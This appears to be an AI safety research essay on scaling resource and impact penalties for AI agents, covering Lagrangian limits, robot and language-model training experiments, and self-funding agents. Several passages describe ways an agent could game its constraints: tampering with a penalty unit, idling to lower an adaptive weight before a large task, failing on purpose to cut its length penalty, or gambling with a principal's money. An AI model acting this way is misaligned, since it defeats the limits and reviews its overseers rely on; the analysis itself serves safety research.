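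Turner has proposed two ways of scaling an impact penalty, and both scale the penalty without scaling the stake. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define impact by the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. An action incurs a penalty if it changes how much reward the agent could obtain on those goals, compared with doing nothing for a step. Since the size of those rewards is arbitrary, they divide the penalty by a scale, which is either the penalty for some mild action or the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. The agent then maximises

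reward − λ · (penalty/scale)

where λ is the weight.

With the second choice of scale, a given λ has much the same effect across different sets of auxiliary goals. In the paper's small simulated worlds, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. It can't achieve any auxiliary goal after that, so the penalty equals the whole scale and the net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes this way, whichever auxiliary goals the designer picked. But if finishing were worth 10, the net reward would be 10 − λ, and a λ of 1.5 would no longer stop the agent, so the designer would have to fix the scale of the main reward as well.

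The other proposal, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, is to measure penalties against the impact of making one paperclip. The designer builds a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when it receives a signal. At every step, the agent estimates the impact of sending that signal, and this estimate is the unit for all other penalties. The designer then chooses how many units, N, to allow the agent. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so an action whose penalty exceeds N units can't be worth taking. This is the V/c limit with V = 1 and c = 1/N.

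The post also describes two safeguards against an agent that might tamper with the unit. The agent incurs a penalty for any action it expects to raise the unit, and the designer can use the smallest non-zero value so far, so that a later increase has no effect. A designer could protect the stake estimate W in a similar way. Because the agent benefits from a lower W, the designer would let the estimate rise during a task but never fall. The drawback is that an overestimate is permanent. If W briefly reaches 1,000,000 on a task worth 10,000, the weight rises to 10,000 and the agent stops work.

 

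Researchers who train language models to reason briefly face a related choice, for questions that differ in difficulty instead of value. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) rejects penalties that standardise answer length, arguing that they tend to even out lengths across easy and hard questions, much as c = kV evens out hours across stakes. Its own penalty is heaviest on short answers and eases as answers get longer, so a model can be brief on simple questions and still think at length about hard ones. *CODA* (2026) describes another method, ASRR, which strengthens the length penalty on a question as the model's success rate on it rises.

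A success rate is easier to measure than a stake, but it measures difficulty, so ASRR would push the model toward a short answer to an easy question even when the question matters a great deal. The success rate also comes from the model's own answers, so a model could in principle reduce its penalty by failing occasionally. This is probably a poor strategy in training, because the model would lose reward for each failure.

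### Letting the weight follow a limit

All the methods so far have the designer choose a weight and find out how much the agent uses. A Lagrangian method reverses this. The designer states a limit B, and after each run a simple rule adjusts the weight:

new weight = old weight + η · (r − B), or 0 if that is negative

Here η is a step size. The weight rises when the agent uses more than B and falls when it uses less. If the process settles at a positive weight, the agent's use equals B, and the weight is the shadow price of the limit.

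For the task worth 10,000, the limit is 9 hours, and the step size and starting weight are both 1. On the first run the agent uses 99 hours, 90 over the limit, so the weight rises by 90 to 91. On the second run it uses about 9.5 hours. Over the following runs the weight rises towards 100 and the agent's use settles at 9 hours. For the task worth 100, the starting weight of 1 is already correct, so it doesn't change. The designer doesn't need to estimate the value of either task to set these weights.

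These are the same weights that c = V/100 would give, so a separate 9-hour limit on each task treats trivial and vital tasks alike, just as rescaling does. A designer who wants to allow more hours for the vital task has to set a higher limit for it. But the limit is in hours, which people can discuss without knowing the agent's utility scale.

The stake still affects how well the rule works. In this example, the weight settles only if the step size η is below V/250, which is 40 for the task worth 10,000 but 0.004 for the task worth 1. With a step size of 1, the weight for the small task never settles. The agent uses nothing at a weight of 1, so the weight drops to 0, and on the next run the agent uses every hour it can get. If 1,000 hours are available, the weight jumps to 991, and the agent does nothing for the next 111 runs while the weight comes back down. Then it uses 1,000 hours again.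 Its average is about 8.9 hours a run, so a monthly report would show its use as within the limit.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a bad step size is still preferable to a bad penalty weight, because it means solving the right problem poorly rather than solving the wrong problem. They tested both on a small classification task that required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, 15 reached the target. The other five were so small that the weight had not risen far enough when training ended.

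The Lagrangian method reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest while meeting the requirement. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight between 1 and 2.15 that worked. The experiment therefore shows that good weights are harder to find than good step sizes, but it covers only one small task. The Lagrangian method added about 5% to the computing per run here and under 2% in the experiment with the half-empty network, where it needs one run instead of seven.

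A stated limit is also harder to relax unnoticed. Lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, whereas anyone can see that a limit has gone from 50 hours to 80. If the limit is impossible to meet, the weight never stops growing, so the operator can tell that something is wrong with the limit. For example, if background processes use 12 hours whatever the agent does, then with a limit of 9 hours and a step size of 1, the weight rises by 3 after every run.

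### A limit that no fixed weight can reach

Sometimes a fixed weight fails even if the designer knows everything about the task. Ramirez and colleagues give an example that minimises cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) being at most some limit ε. The best permitted answer is x = arcsin(ε), which uses the limit exactly. A fixed penalty turns the problem into minimising

cos(x) + c · sin(x)

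If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and the limit is broken. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where none of the allowance is used. At c = 1 the two ends are equally good, and the answer in between is never optimal.

If r = sin(x) is the amount of the resource used, the score is 1 − √(1 − r²). Each additional unit of the resource adds more to the score than the last, so under a fixed penalty per unit the agent uses either all of the resource or none. With a limit of 0.5, the agent could score about 0.13, but no fixed penalty per unit leads it to use that amount. The shadow price of the limit is about 0.58, and with a penalty of that size per unit the agent uses the full amount, twice the limit.

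The basic adjustment rule fails here too. The agent switches between everything and nothing as the weight crosses 1, so the process swings back and forth. Ramirez and colleagues had to add a term to the weight that responds immediately to the current overrun, alongside the part that accumulates over time. This is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty of the kind described earlier. With enough of this damping, the process reached the right answer at all the limits they tested. But the designer has to choose the amount of damping, and they concede that such settings discourage people from using these methods.

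### Limits on average use

A designer can limit the average hours across many tasks, rather than the hours on each task, and apply one weight to all of them. In the opening example, the agent spends 0, 9 and 99 hours on the three tasks at a weight of 1, an average of 36. Setting an average limit of 36 hours therefore gives a weight of 1 and the same hours. The important task gets most of the time, as the operator would probably want, and the total is limited. If all three stakes become 100 times larger, the weight rises to 100 and the hours stay the same.

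*LACONIC* (2026) uses this approach to control the length of language models' answers. It sets a budget for the average number of tokens per answer and allows individual answers to exceed it, because an olympiad problem normally takes more tokens than simple arithmetic. *Leash* (2025) likewise raises the penalty weight when the average length is above a target and lowers it when it is below. Because *Leash* gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one −1, the model has an incentive to use more tokens where they improve accuracy, but no incentive to use more on a question because it is more important.

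A limit on average hours doesn't prevent one very valuable task from taking most of the time. If a fourth task worth 1,000,000 is added to the other three and the average stays at 36 hours, the total allowed is 144 hours and the weight rises to about 57. The new task takes 131 of those hours, and the task worth 10,000 drops from 99 hours to 12. The total stays within the limit, but the limit fails if its purpose was to let a person review each task after 50 hours.

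The designer can also fix the score and let resource use follow. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) sets a performance threshold and looks for the smallest length budget that meets it. The budget shrinks while performance is good enough and expands when it isn't. In the opening example, a threshold of 0.9 would give each task 9 hours. This suits a designer who knows what quality they need but not how many resources it should take. But a threshold doesn't limit resource use. If the agent can solve at most 90% of its problems and the designer sets the threshold at 95%, the rule will keep expanding the budget.

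### When the adjustment stops

Training usually ends before the agent meets its most valuable tasks. Suppose a designer trains an agent on tasks worth about 100 with a limit of 9 hours, and the weight settles at 1. If the agent then pursues the objective with that weight, it will use 99 hours on a task worth 10,000. The adaptive method finds the right weight for the training tasks, but the weight no longer changes after training. Ramirez and colleagues similarly note that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training examples and break it on new ones. They add that a fixed penalty is no better.

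If the adjustment continues after training, it reacts only after an overrun, so the first task worth 10,000 still takes 99 hours. An agent that plans ahead could also exploit the rule. With a limit of 9 hours and a step size of 1, every idle run lowers the weight by 9. If the weight is 100 and the agent has eleven trivial tasks before a large one, it can skip all eleven to bring the weight down to 1, then use 99 hours on the large task.

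Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often more natural than a limit for a soft preference or a quantity with no clear threshold, and that a fixed weight with moderate tuning is often good enough. An operator who wants the agent not to waste compute has such a preference, and can set c to what an hour costs. But the 50-hour review is a requirement, so the designer needs a limit that holds on the first large task as well as on later ones.

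## What experiments with fixed penalties found

Most experiments with fixed penalties apply the penalty during training. Researchers subtract it from the reward, train an agent at several penalty weights, and measure what each version does. The older experiments, from 2017 to 2023, used simulated robots that had to save power or stay in a safe area. Recent ones train language models to reason in fewer tokens. A weight that works on one task often fails on another. The cause may be the trade-off between stake and penalty, or the agent may have failed to learn a good plan that the penalty would have allowed.

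### Robots that run or stand still

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to run in a wide circle. The safe region was narrower than the circle, so the ant had to give up some reward to stay inside the region. The ant could leave the region, but it incurred a penalty for each step outside and a further one for the estimated chance that it would soon leave.

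At a weight of 1, the ants pursued the reward and incurred massive penalties. At a weight of 5, they avoided the penalties but never learned to earn any reward. A designer who tried weights in steps of ten could easily miss the range between 1 and 5.

It's possible that no weight in that range works either. If the ant's best plan jumps from one extreme to the other, as in the example with cos(x) and sin(x), no fixed weight produces a compromise. Or there may be a good compromise at a weight of 5 that the ant never found, because an untrained ant leaves the safe region long before it can run in a circle. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

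In a similar case, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk over rough ground (*Value constrained model-free continuous control*). Its reward was its forward speed in metres per second, and its penalty was a fixed weight times the power its motors used in watts. At a penalty weight of 0.003, the robot stood still and used 55 watts. At 0.001, it ran to the end of the course at about 1.25 m/s and used 775 watts. At 0.0001, it ran at the same speed but used 1,656 watts.

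With a different training method, a robot learned to walk at 0.55 m/s on 143 watts. At a weight of 0.003, that walk would earn 0.55 − 0.43 = 0.12 per step, while standing still earns −0.16. Walking beats both standing and running at any weight between about 0.0011 and 0.0062. So 0.003 was a reasonable weight, and the robot that stood still had missed a better plan. It probably learned to stop because its first clumsy movements used power without moving it forward.

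An agent trained under a penalty may do nothing because it never discovered what it could gain, so its inaction doesn't show that the penalty outweighs the stake. A more capable agent, or the same one after more training, might use far more resources at the same penalty weight.

Achiam and colleagues trained the ant with a penalty weight that adjusted itself during training, much like the adaptive multiplier described earlier. The ant stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round, when it learned to run. The weight needed to restrain it then rose faster than the adjustment rule could follow, and the penalties spiked. A fixed weight chosen before the ant could run could not have risen at all. Starting the adjustable weight at a very high value of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could substantially reduce the reward.

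### One robot, several target speeds

Bohez and colleagues also capped Minitaur's reward at a target speed, which works like a bound on utility. With a target of 0.5 m/s and a weight of 0.001, the robot moved at 0.63 m/s and used 251 watts, about a third of the power it used when extra speed always earned more reward.

They then trained a single robot to handle any target speed from 0 to 0.5 m/s, and gave it the target each time. The table shows its speed and power use at three targets.

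| Penalty weight | Target 0.1 m/s | Target 0.3 m/s | Target 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 m/s, 54 W | 0 m/s, 54 W | 0 m/s, 52 W |
| 0.001 | 0.10 m/s, 159 W | 0.28 m/s, 315 W | 0.40 m/s, 366 W |
| 0.0003 | 0.31 m/s, 324 W | 0.46 m/s, 336 W | 0.51 m/s, 594 W |
| 0.0001 | 0.47 m/s, 619 W | 0.72 m/s, 747 W | 0.77 m/s, 1,026 W |
| Adaptive | 0.10 m/s, 142 W | 0.32 m/s, 188 W | 0.55 m/s, 361 W |

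No fixed penalty weight works at every target speed. A weight of 0.001 works best at the lower speeds, but the robot then fails to reach 0.5 m/s. With a weight of 0.0003, the robot meets the highest target almost exactly but moves three times too fast at the lowest.

The break-even rule explains the shortfall fairly well. Under the adaptive method, going from 0.45 to 0.55 m/s took another 109 watts, so each extra watt gained about 0.0009 m/s. That is slightly too little to justify the extra power at a weight of 0.001. The robot responds correctly to the linear penalty, but the designer set the weight too high for that target.

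But the robot earned the same reward for each metre per second at every target, and the target only set where the reward stopped. A higher target therefore isn't a higher stake in the sense of the opening example. That is why the faster targets required a lower weight, whereas a higher stake requires a higher one.

A fixed penalty can also be much too weak without anyone noticing from the task score. In another test, a simulated humanoid had to stand up and stay upright. The standard version of the task includes a small bonus for gentle movements. Humanoids trained with that bonus exerted 27.5 units of effort on average, compared with 37.2 without it. The adaptive method cut effort to 5.6. All three groups scored between 0.95 and 0.97 out of 1.

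### Different robots and the same weights

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried the same fixed weights on six simulated robots. To make the robots' motors last longer, they penalized torque, the turning force a motor applies, and aimed for an average below 25%. Each table cell gives the average torque, then the task reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.00001 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Adaptive |
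|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 37.4%, 65 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 28.4%, 3,199 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 31.4%, 1,768 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.1%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 40.8%, 2,462 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
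| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 35.9%, 1,234 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

No fixed penalty weight brought all six robots under the 25% torque limit. A weight of 0.1 worked well on Ant, which kept about three quarters of its reward. With the same weight, HalfCheetah lost all of its reward, and Swimmer lost most of its reward but still exceeded the torque limit.

Tessler and colleagues conclude that robots with higher rewards need larger penalty weights, which would support the main argument about stakes, but their numbers fit this conclusion poorly. Without a penalty, Swimmer has the smallest reward of the six robots, so it should be the easiest to restrain. Yet at a weight of 0.1, Swimmer broke the limit, while Hopper, with 28 times the reward, stayed well within it.

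The break-even rule depends on the marginal gain, here the extra reward from a little more torque at the limit, and not on total reward. A robot could earn thousands of units with hardly any torque and have little reason to use more. Robots differ in their returns as well as their stakes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the stake. To isolate it, the researchers would have to multiply one robot's reward by different constants and keep everything else the same.

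Some of the results show that training had not found the best plans. With the best plan at each weight, an agent would never use more torque as the weight rose, but Humanoid used slightly more at a weight of 100 than with no penalty. Its reward also nearly doubled when the weight went from 0 to 0.1, although an agent with no penalty could have chosen the same plan. The adaptive method had trouble too, as Walker used about as much torque under it as with no penalty but earned far less reward.

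Tessler and colleagues point out that an agent's reward grows as it learns. They worry that a large penalty weight overwhelms the small rewards available early in training, so the agent concentrates on staying within the limit and settles on a poor plan. Achiam and colleagues' ant had the opposite problem, because its weight was too small once the agent improved. The same fixed weight can be too strict early in training and too lenient later.

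*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a larger search. It tested eight weights, from 0.00001 to 100, on five of these robots with a torque limit of 0.4, and no weight was good on every task. Weights of 0.00001 and 0.0001 gave rewards of about 4,000 on Ant and 7,500 on HalfCheetah, while a weight of 0.1 gave 200 on Swimmer. Weights of 0.1 or less usually led to more reward and more torque than weights of 1 or more.

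Hu and colleagues investigated a flaw in their own setup, which combined reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of agents and breeds from the best. The learning part subtracted the penalty, but the evolutionary part picked the best agents by reward alone. On HalfCheetah, even at weights of 1 to 100, violations of the limit fell quickly at first and then grew again between 100,000 and 500,000 training steps. They attribute the increase to experience from agents bred without regard for the limit. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of the weight, but they show that a penalty has to apply at every stage where a developer selects agents, including a final choice that would otherwise be made by task score alone.

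### A case where the weight hardly mattered

A fixed penalty worked much better in the 2026 exploration experiments by Wolf and colleagues. Their agent had to visit the squares of a small grid as evenly as possible while keeping a safety cost within a limit, and any excess incurred the squared penalty described earlier. Once the penalty's weight was large enough to enforce the limit, varying it across several orders of magnitude made almost no difference to how well the agent explored.

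The main effect of a needlessly large weight was longer training. At a weight of 0.005, the agent took about 2,200 rounds to settle, compared with 5,000 at a weight of 1 and 10,000 at a weight of 100. In a second task, the agent had to explore by swinging a pole on a moving cart without letting the cart stray too far. Weights of 10, 50, 100 and 200 gave exploration scores between 787 and 826, but runs at the same weight varied by more than 200, so the differences between weights mean little.

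The fixed penalty was also steadier than an adaptive multiplier that the researchers had tuned for comparison. During the last 1,000 rounds on the grid, the agent with the fixed penalty was within 0.1 of meeting the limit 97% of the time, compared with 65% for the adaptive method, which kept crossing the limit.

The robots were penalised for all the torque or power they used, while the exploring agent was penalised only for an excess. This probably explains much of the contrast between them. The exploring agent could also earn some reward from almost any varied behaviour, so it was less likely to settle on doing nothing. The experiments didn't test larger stakes, because each task kept the same reward throughout.

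### Charging language models for tokens

With a simple length penalty, a language model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a fixed amount for every token. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes two problems with using the same amount per token on every question. On hard questions, the penalty can dominate the reward for a long, correct answer. A penalty mild enough for those questions does too little to discourage padding on easy ones.

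*PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family averaged 687 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 12,228 on AIME 2024, a competition for strong mathematics students. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.0001, a correct answer of average length earns 0.93 on GSM8K and −0.22 on AIME. A wrong guess of 500 tokens earns −0.05, so the model gets a higher reward for guessing than for solving the competition problem. The penalty exceeds the value of a correct answer once the response passes the V/c limit, which here is 1/0.0001 = 10,000 tokens.

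Cutting the penalty to 0.00001 raises the reward for the long answer to 0.88. But halving the length of the easy answer then raises its reward by only about 0.003, which is unlikely to teach the model much.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* reports that when the penalty's weight is too high, some long, correct answers earn almost nothing, so the model produces them less often. Accuracy collapses once the answers become too short for the model to work the problems out. The paper proposes adding a length term to the reward of 1 instead of subtracting a length penalty, which keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers further apart.

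The same arithmetic applies to tool calls. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each web search subtracts 0.1, a correct answer after ten searches has a net reward of zero, and the reward gives a model no incentive to attempt questions that need eleven.

### Varying the charge with difficulty

Feng and colleagues compare a uniform penalty with one that depends on difficulty. Their model writes eight answers to each training question, and the share that are correct is the pass rate, ρ. An answer's reward is

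(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α · (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min)

where L is its length, and L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths among the eight answers. The weight α is 1 − cos(πρ/2), which is 1 when every answer is correct, about 0.29 when half are, 0.02 when one in eight is, and 0 when none are.

Even with a constant α, the penalty per token is smaller on questions where the answers vary more in length, because the penalty is divided by the range of lengths. Each extra token subtracts 0.005α if the eight answers run from 300 to 500 tokens, but only 0.0001α if they run from 5,000 to 15,000.

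The table gives accuracy and average tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model. The second row shows Efficient-R, an earlier method with a uniform length penalty, and the third shows *PACE* without its adjustment for difficulty. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems that are generally easier than those in AIME.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.7%, 12,228 | 38.6%, 12,977 | 92.8%, 3,832 |
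| Efficient-R | 51.9%, 7,464 | 33.3%, 8,902 | 88.5%, 1,306 |
| PACE, no difficulty adjustment | 42.5%, 5,396 | 31.6%, 6,538 | 80.2%, 1,414 |
| PACE | 52.7%, 5,525 | 39.4%, 5,849 | 93.1%, 1,490 |

Removing the adjustment for difficulty lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points, but answers stayed about the same length, so using too few tokens can't fully explain the loss. Feng and colleagues attribute it to a collapse in reasoning during training, and they saw the training updates become unstable. They found a similar pattern with a second penalty formula. On AIME 2024, for instance, a static version scored 47.0% with 6,714 tokens, while their version scored 51.7% with 6,873.

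In one test, the damage was worst on hard questions. *PACE* has a second safeguard, which protects the first few hundred tokens of each answer early in training. A model trained without either safeguard scored 96% on the easiest level of MATH500 and 7% on the hardest. But Efficient-R lost more on the easy word problems of GSM8K (4.3 points) than on the harder AIME 2024 (0.8 points).

Part of the explanation may lie in how the training method handles rewards. Feng and colleagues use GRPO, a common algorithm that compares the eight answers to a question with one another. It subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the penalty weight is constant. The rewards then differ only because of length, and the division cancels the weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than average gets a score of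 −1 whether the weight is 0.01 or 1. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero makes no practical difference.)

A uniform penalty therefore trains the model to give shorter wrong answers on every question it can't yet solve, and lowering the penalty's weight doesn't weaken this effect. Feng and colleagues' formula removes the effect by setting α to 0 on those questions, which makes all eight rewards equal. When all eight answers are right, they all get the reward for a correct answer, so raising that stake from 1 to 10,000 would change nothing. The ratio of stake to penalty only matters on questions where some answers are right and others are wrong.

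Other recent methods also relax the penalty on hard questions. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalizes an answer only for the length beyond a threshold close to the maximum. For correct answers, it multiplies the penalty by a power of the pass rate. If the exponent is 1 and only one answer in eight is correct, a long correct answer gets an eighth of the usual penalty. An answer that reaches the maximum without finishing gets the full penalty however hard the question is, so that the model can't gain by using up its whole allowance.

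*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the maximum length. It also adds a length reward that depends on difficulty. Ignoring that length reward, a model whose answer would be wrong if it stopped now raises its expected reward by continuing only if it is more likely to reach a correct answer than to exceed the limit.

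A developer can also train with a stated token budget. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), ThinkPrune cuts off and penalizes answers that exceed a strict limit, while AnytimeReasoner trains models under budgets of many different sizes. A model trained with ThinkPrune can't exceed the limit during training, however large the reward, but it may do so once the developer removes the limit.

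### A test that varies only the stake

All these experiments show that the ratio of reward to penalty during training affects what an agent learns. None of them shows a trained agent accepting a larger penalty because it has read that a task is valuable. The robots had no information about how much a run was worth, and the language models' penalties varied with difficulty, not value.

A direct test would give the same agent the same problems with the same penalty per attempt, and change only the stated value of success. Researchers could choose problems that a model solves about 9.5% of the time and ask the agent to decide in advance how many attempts to make. The formula for exponential returns gives the following best choices.

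| Value of success | Price per attempt | Best number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 69 |

An agent that weighs the stake against the penalty would make about three times as many attempts in the second case as in the first, while an agent with a fixed habit would make the same number every time. The third and fourth cases identify an agent that merely reacts to big numbers, since it would make more attempts in the third case than in the first even though the ratio of stake to penalty is the same. The researchers could then add an instruction to make at most 50 attempts and see whether the agent still follows it when success is worth 10,000.

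The agent should know the success rate and commit to a number of attempts in advance. If it didn't know the rate, it might reasonably commit to 9 attempts in the first case and 99 in the second. If it could stop once it succeeded, it would make about 10.5 attempts on average in both cases, so even an agent that calculated perfectly would seem to ignore the stake.

A puzzle like this might only measure whether a model can do the arithmetic. In a more realistic version, the researchers could ask a coding agent to fix a bug, tell it that compute costs $3 per GPU-hour, and say that the bug costs the company either $100 or $1 million a day. Randomly assigning the two descriptions to the same bugs would keep differences in difficulty from distorting the comparison. The researchers would mainly measure how many GPU-hours the agent used before it stopped.

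To find out what a training penalty teaches, the researchers would have to train models themselves. They could train one model on questions with stated stakes between 10 and 100, scaling its reward to the stakes and subtracting a fixed penalty per token. They could train a second model on the same questions with a stake of 50 every time, then test both at 10,000. If only the first model used more tokens at 10,000, it would have learned to weigh stakes because they varied in training. If the second did too, a developer couldn't rely on uniform training stakes to produce a harmless habit of stopping early. The researchers should avoid rescaling rewards within each question as GRPO does, because questions that the model always answers correctly would then teach it to be brief at every stake.

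If the agent uses more resources as the stated stake rises, that would be fairly strong evidence that the penalty won't restrain it on valuable tasks. A flat result would be harder to interpret, because the agent may have a habit that persists at any stake, or it may not believe that a bug in a test environment costs anyone a million dollars a day.

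## Agents that earn the money they spend

In all the cases so far, the agent could not recover what it spent. An agent that runs a business can earn its money back, so its spending can grow very large even when its task has a small stake.

Suppose a designer charges an agent for money with the objective

V · u − c · (dollars spent − dollars earned)

The quantity in brackets is net spending. If the agent buys stock for $100 and sells it for $120, net spending falls by $20 and the objective rises by 20c. The penalty therefore rewards profit, and the agent gains by expanding any activity that returns more than it costs, whether or not it helps with the task. Raising the penalty weight c makes this worse, since the same sale adds 20 units to the objective when c is 1 and 20,000 when c is 1,000.

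If the designer stops the penalty from falling below zero, profit earns no bonus, but the agent can still spend any amount without penalty as long as its revenue covers it.

### Gross and net limits

Suppose an agent starts with $100, earns a 20% return in each cycle of buying and selling, and reinvests everything. After 25 cycles it has

100 × 1.2^25 ≈ $9,540

Its gross spending, which is everything it has paid out, is 100 + 120 + 144 and so on for 25 terms:

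100 × (1.2^25 − 1)/0.2 ≈ $47,200

A $100 limit on net spending blocks none of these purchases, because each time the agent has just spent all its money, it has paid out exactly $100 more than it has earned. The agent buys $100 of stock in the first cycle and about $7,950 in the 25th, but an operator who watched only net spending would see the same $100 peak in both.

The net limit still protects the owner, who can't lose more than $100 unless the agent runs up debts, but it doesn't limit how much business the agent does.

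No business returns 20% forever. Suppose s dollars of stock in a vending machine bring in 20√s dollars per cycle. The agent follows the break-even rule and buys $100 of stock, because the next dollar would bring in less than a dollar. It makes the same purchase whether it has $100 or $100,000 in the bank. The market limits the agent's spending only until the agent can open a second machine.

### Three reasons to earn

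The agent's goal may be to increase its bank balance. It then wants every certain profit, however large its balance already is. This holds even if its utility is bounded, as with the CARA agent.

Money may instead be a means to another goal. In the task with exponential returns, an agent with a penalty of 1 per GPU-hour and a stake of 10,000 wants 69 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour these cost $207, but the agent has only $100, enough for 33. If it can earn 20% per trading cycle without using GPU-hours, and delay doesn't lower its utility, it will trade for four cycles, until it has $207.36, and then do the task. An agent with a stake of a million wants 115 hours and will trade for seven cycles. If they couldn't earn money, the $100 grant would limit both agents to 33 hours. Unlike an agent that wants money for its own sake, each of these agents has a limit to how much money it can use, but that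 limit rises with the stake and is unbounded if stakes are.

An agent may need money to keep running, because it has to pay for its own computing and stops when it can't. Whatever its goal is, such an agent has a reason to earn money, since it can't achieve much after it stops. An owner can remove this reason by paying the agent's bills, but that wouldn't change the behaviour of an agent whose goal is money.

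### When running out of money ends the run

An agent that stops at a zero balance also treats risk differently. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a survival bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. In the survival version, each gain or loss changes the agent's budget, and the run ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent maximises its expected total payoff over a fixed number of rounds and has no built-in attitude to risk.

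With a budget of b, the value of an action is

E[max(−b, payoff)] + E[value of the remaining rounds, if the agent survives]

The first term makes risk attractive because the agent can't lose more than it has, which economists call limited liability. The second term has the opposite effect, because an agent that runs out of money loses all its future earnings.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent with $1 chooses each round between a certain gain of $1 and a coin flip that wins or loses $10. With three rounds, taking the dollar every time leaves the agent with $4. Flipping first and then taking the dollar twice gives it an even chance of finishing with $13 or nothing. That's worth $6.50 on average, so the flip is better, although its average payoff would be zero if the agent had to pay its losses in full. With ten rounds, always taking the dollar leaves the agent with $11, while flipping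 first and then playing safe gives it an even chance of $20 or nothing, worth $10 on average, so it should start with the safe dollar.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. An agent with a low budget takes risks for their upside when little time is left, but is overcautious when a long time is left, giving up average earnings to keep operating. With a large enough budget, it picks whatever pays best on average, as it would if it could not be forced to stop. The budget it needs for this falls as the end approaches, because it has fewer possible losses left to survive.

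This causes trouble for the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant's budget is its user's satisfaction, and the user leaves when it runs out. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, an average gain of 7. An extremely detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, an average gain of 4.5, so the user would prefer the moderate answer. But if the assistant has 10 points and one answer left to give, it can't lose more than 10 either way. Its average gain becomes 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so it gives the detailed one. If that answer goes badly, the principal bears the other 90 points of the loss.

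A larger penalty for the bad outcome wouldn't change this choice, because the assistant would lose only the 10 points it has even if the penalty were a million. This is like the GPU-hour penalty with a maximum of 100, except that the maximum is now the agent's own remaining budget. The principal can instead make a safe action more rewarding. Asking the user for more detail always gains 1 point, and the assistant would choose to ask if the principal raised that gain above 9. This works only if some action can never lead to the bad outcome, and there may not be one.

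The agent and its principal can also disagree because they plan over different periods. The principal may care about the next five years while the agent plans for the next month, and a low balance near the end of the month encourages the agent to gamble. Having it plan further ahead can correct this. But if the safe action improves the chance of survival by 1 percentage point instead of 10, the agent has to plan roughly ten times as many extra rounds ahead before it prefers safety.

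The theory assumes one resource, known probabilities and perfect calculation. In a small test, Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin problem to five language models from 2024 and 2025. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3) chose the coin flip when told to think as much as they needed, but took the safe dollar when told to think little. The two models without extended reasoning also took the safe dollar. With ten rounds, every model did. The researchers present the test as an illustration without statistical weight, but it suggests that better reasoning could make an agent more willing to gamble its owner's money, and testing a weaker model wouldn't reveal this.

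### What agents have earned from real customers

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its operating costs, which are model use, outside tools, cloud computing, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. They cite benchmarks in which agents produced enough value on some tasks to cover these costs, but the benchmarks tested isolated tasks, and a business has to keep finding new ones. They also cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post.

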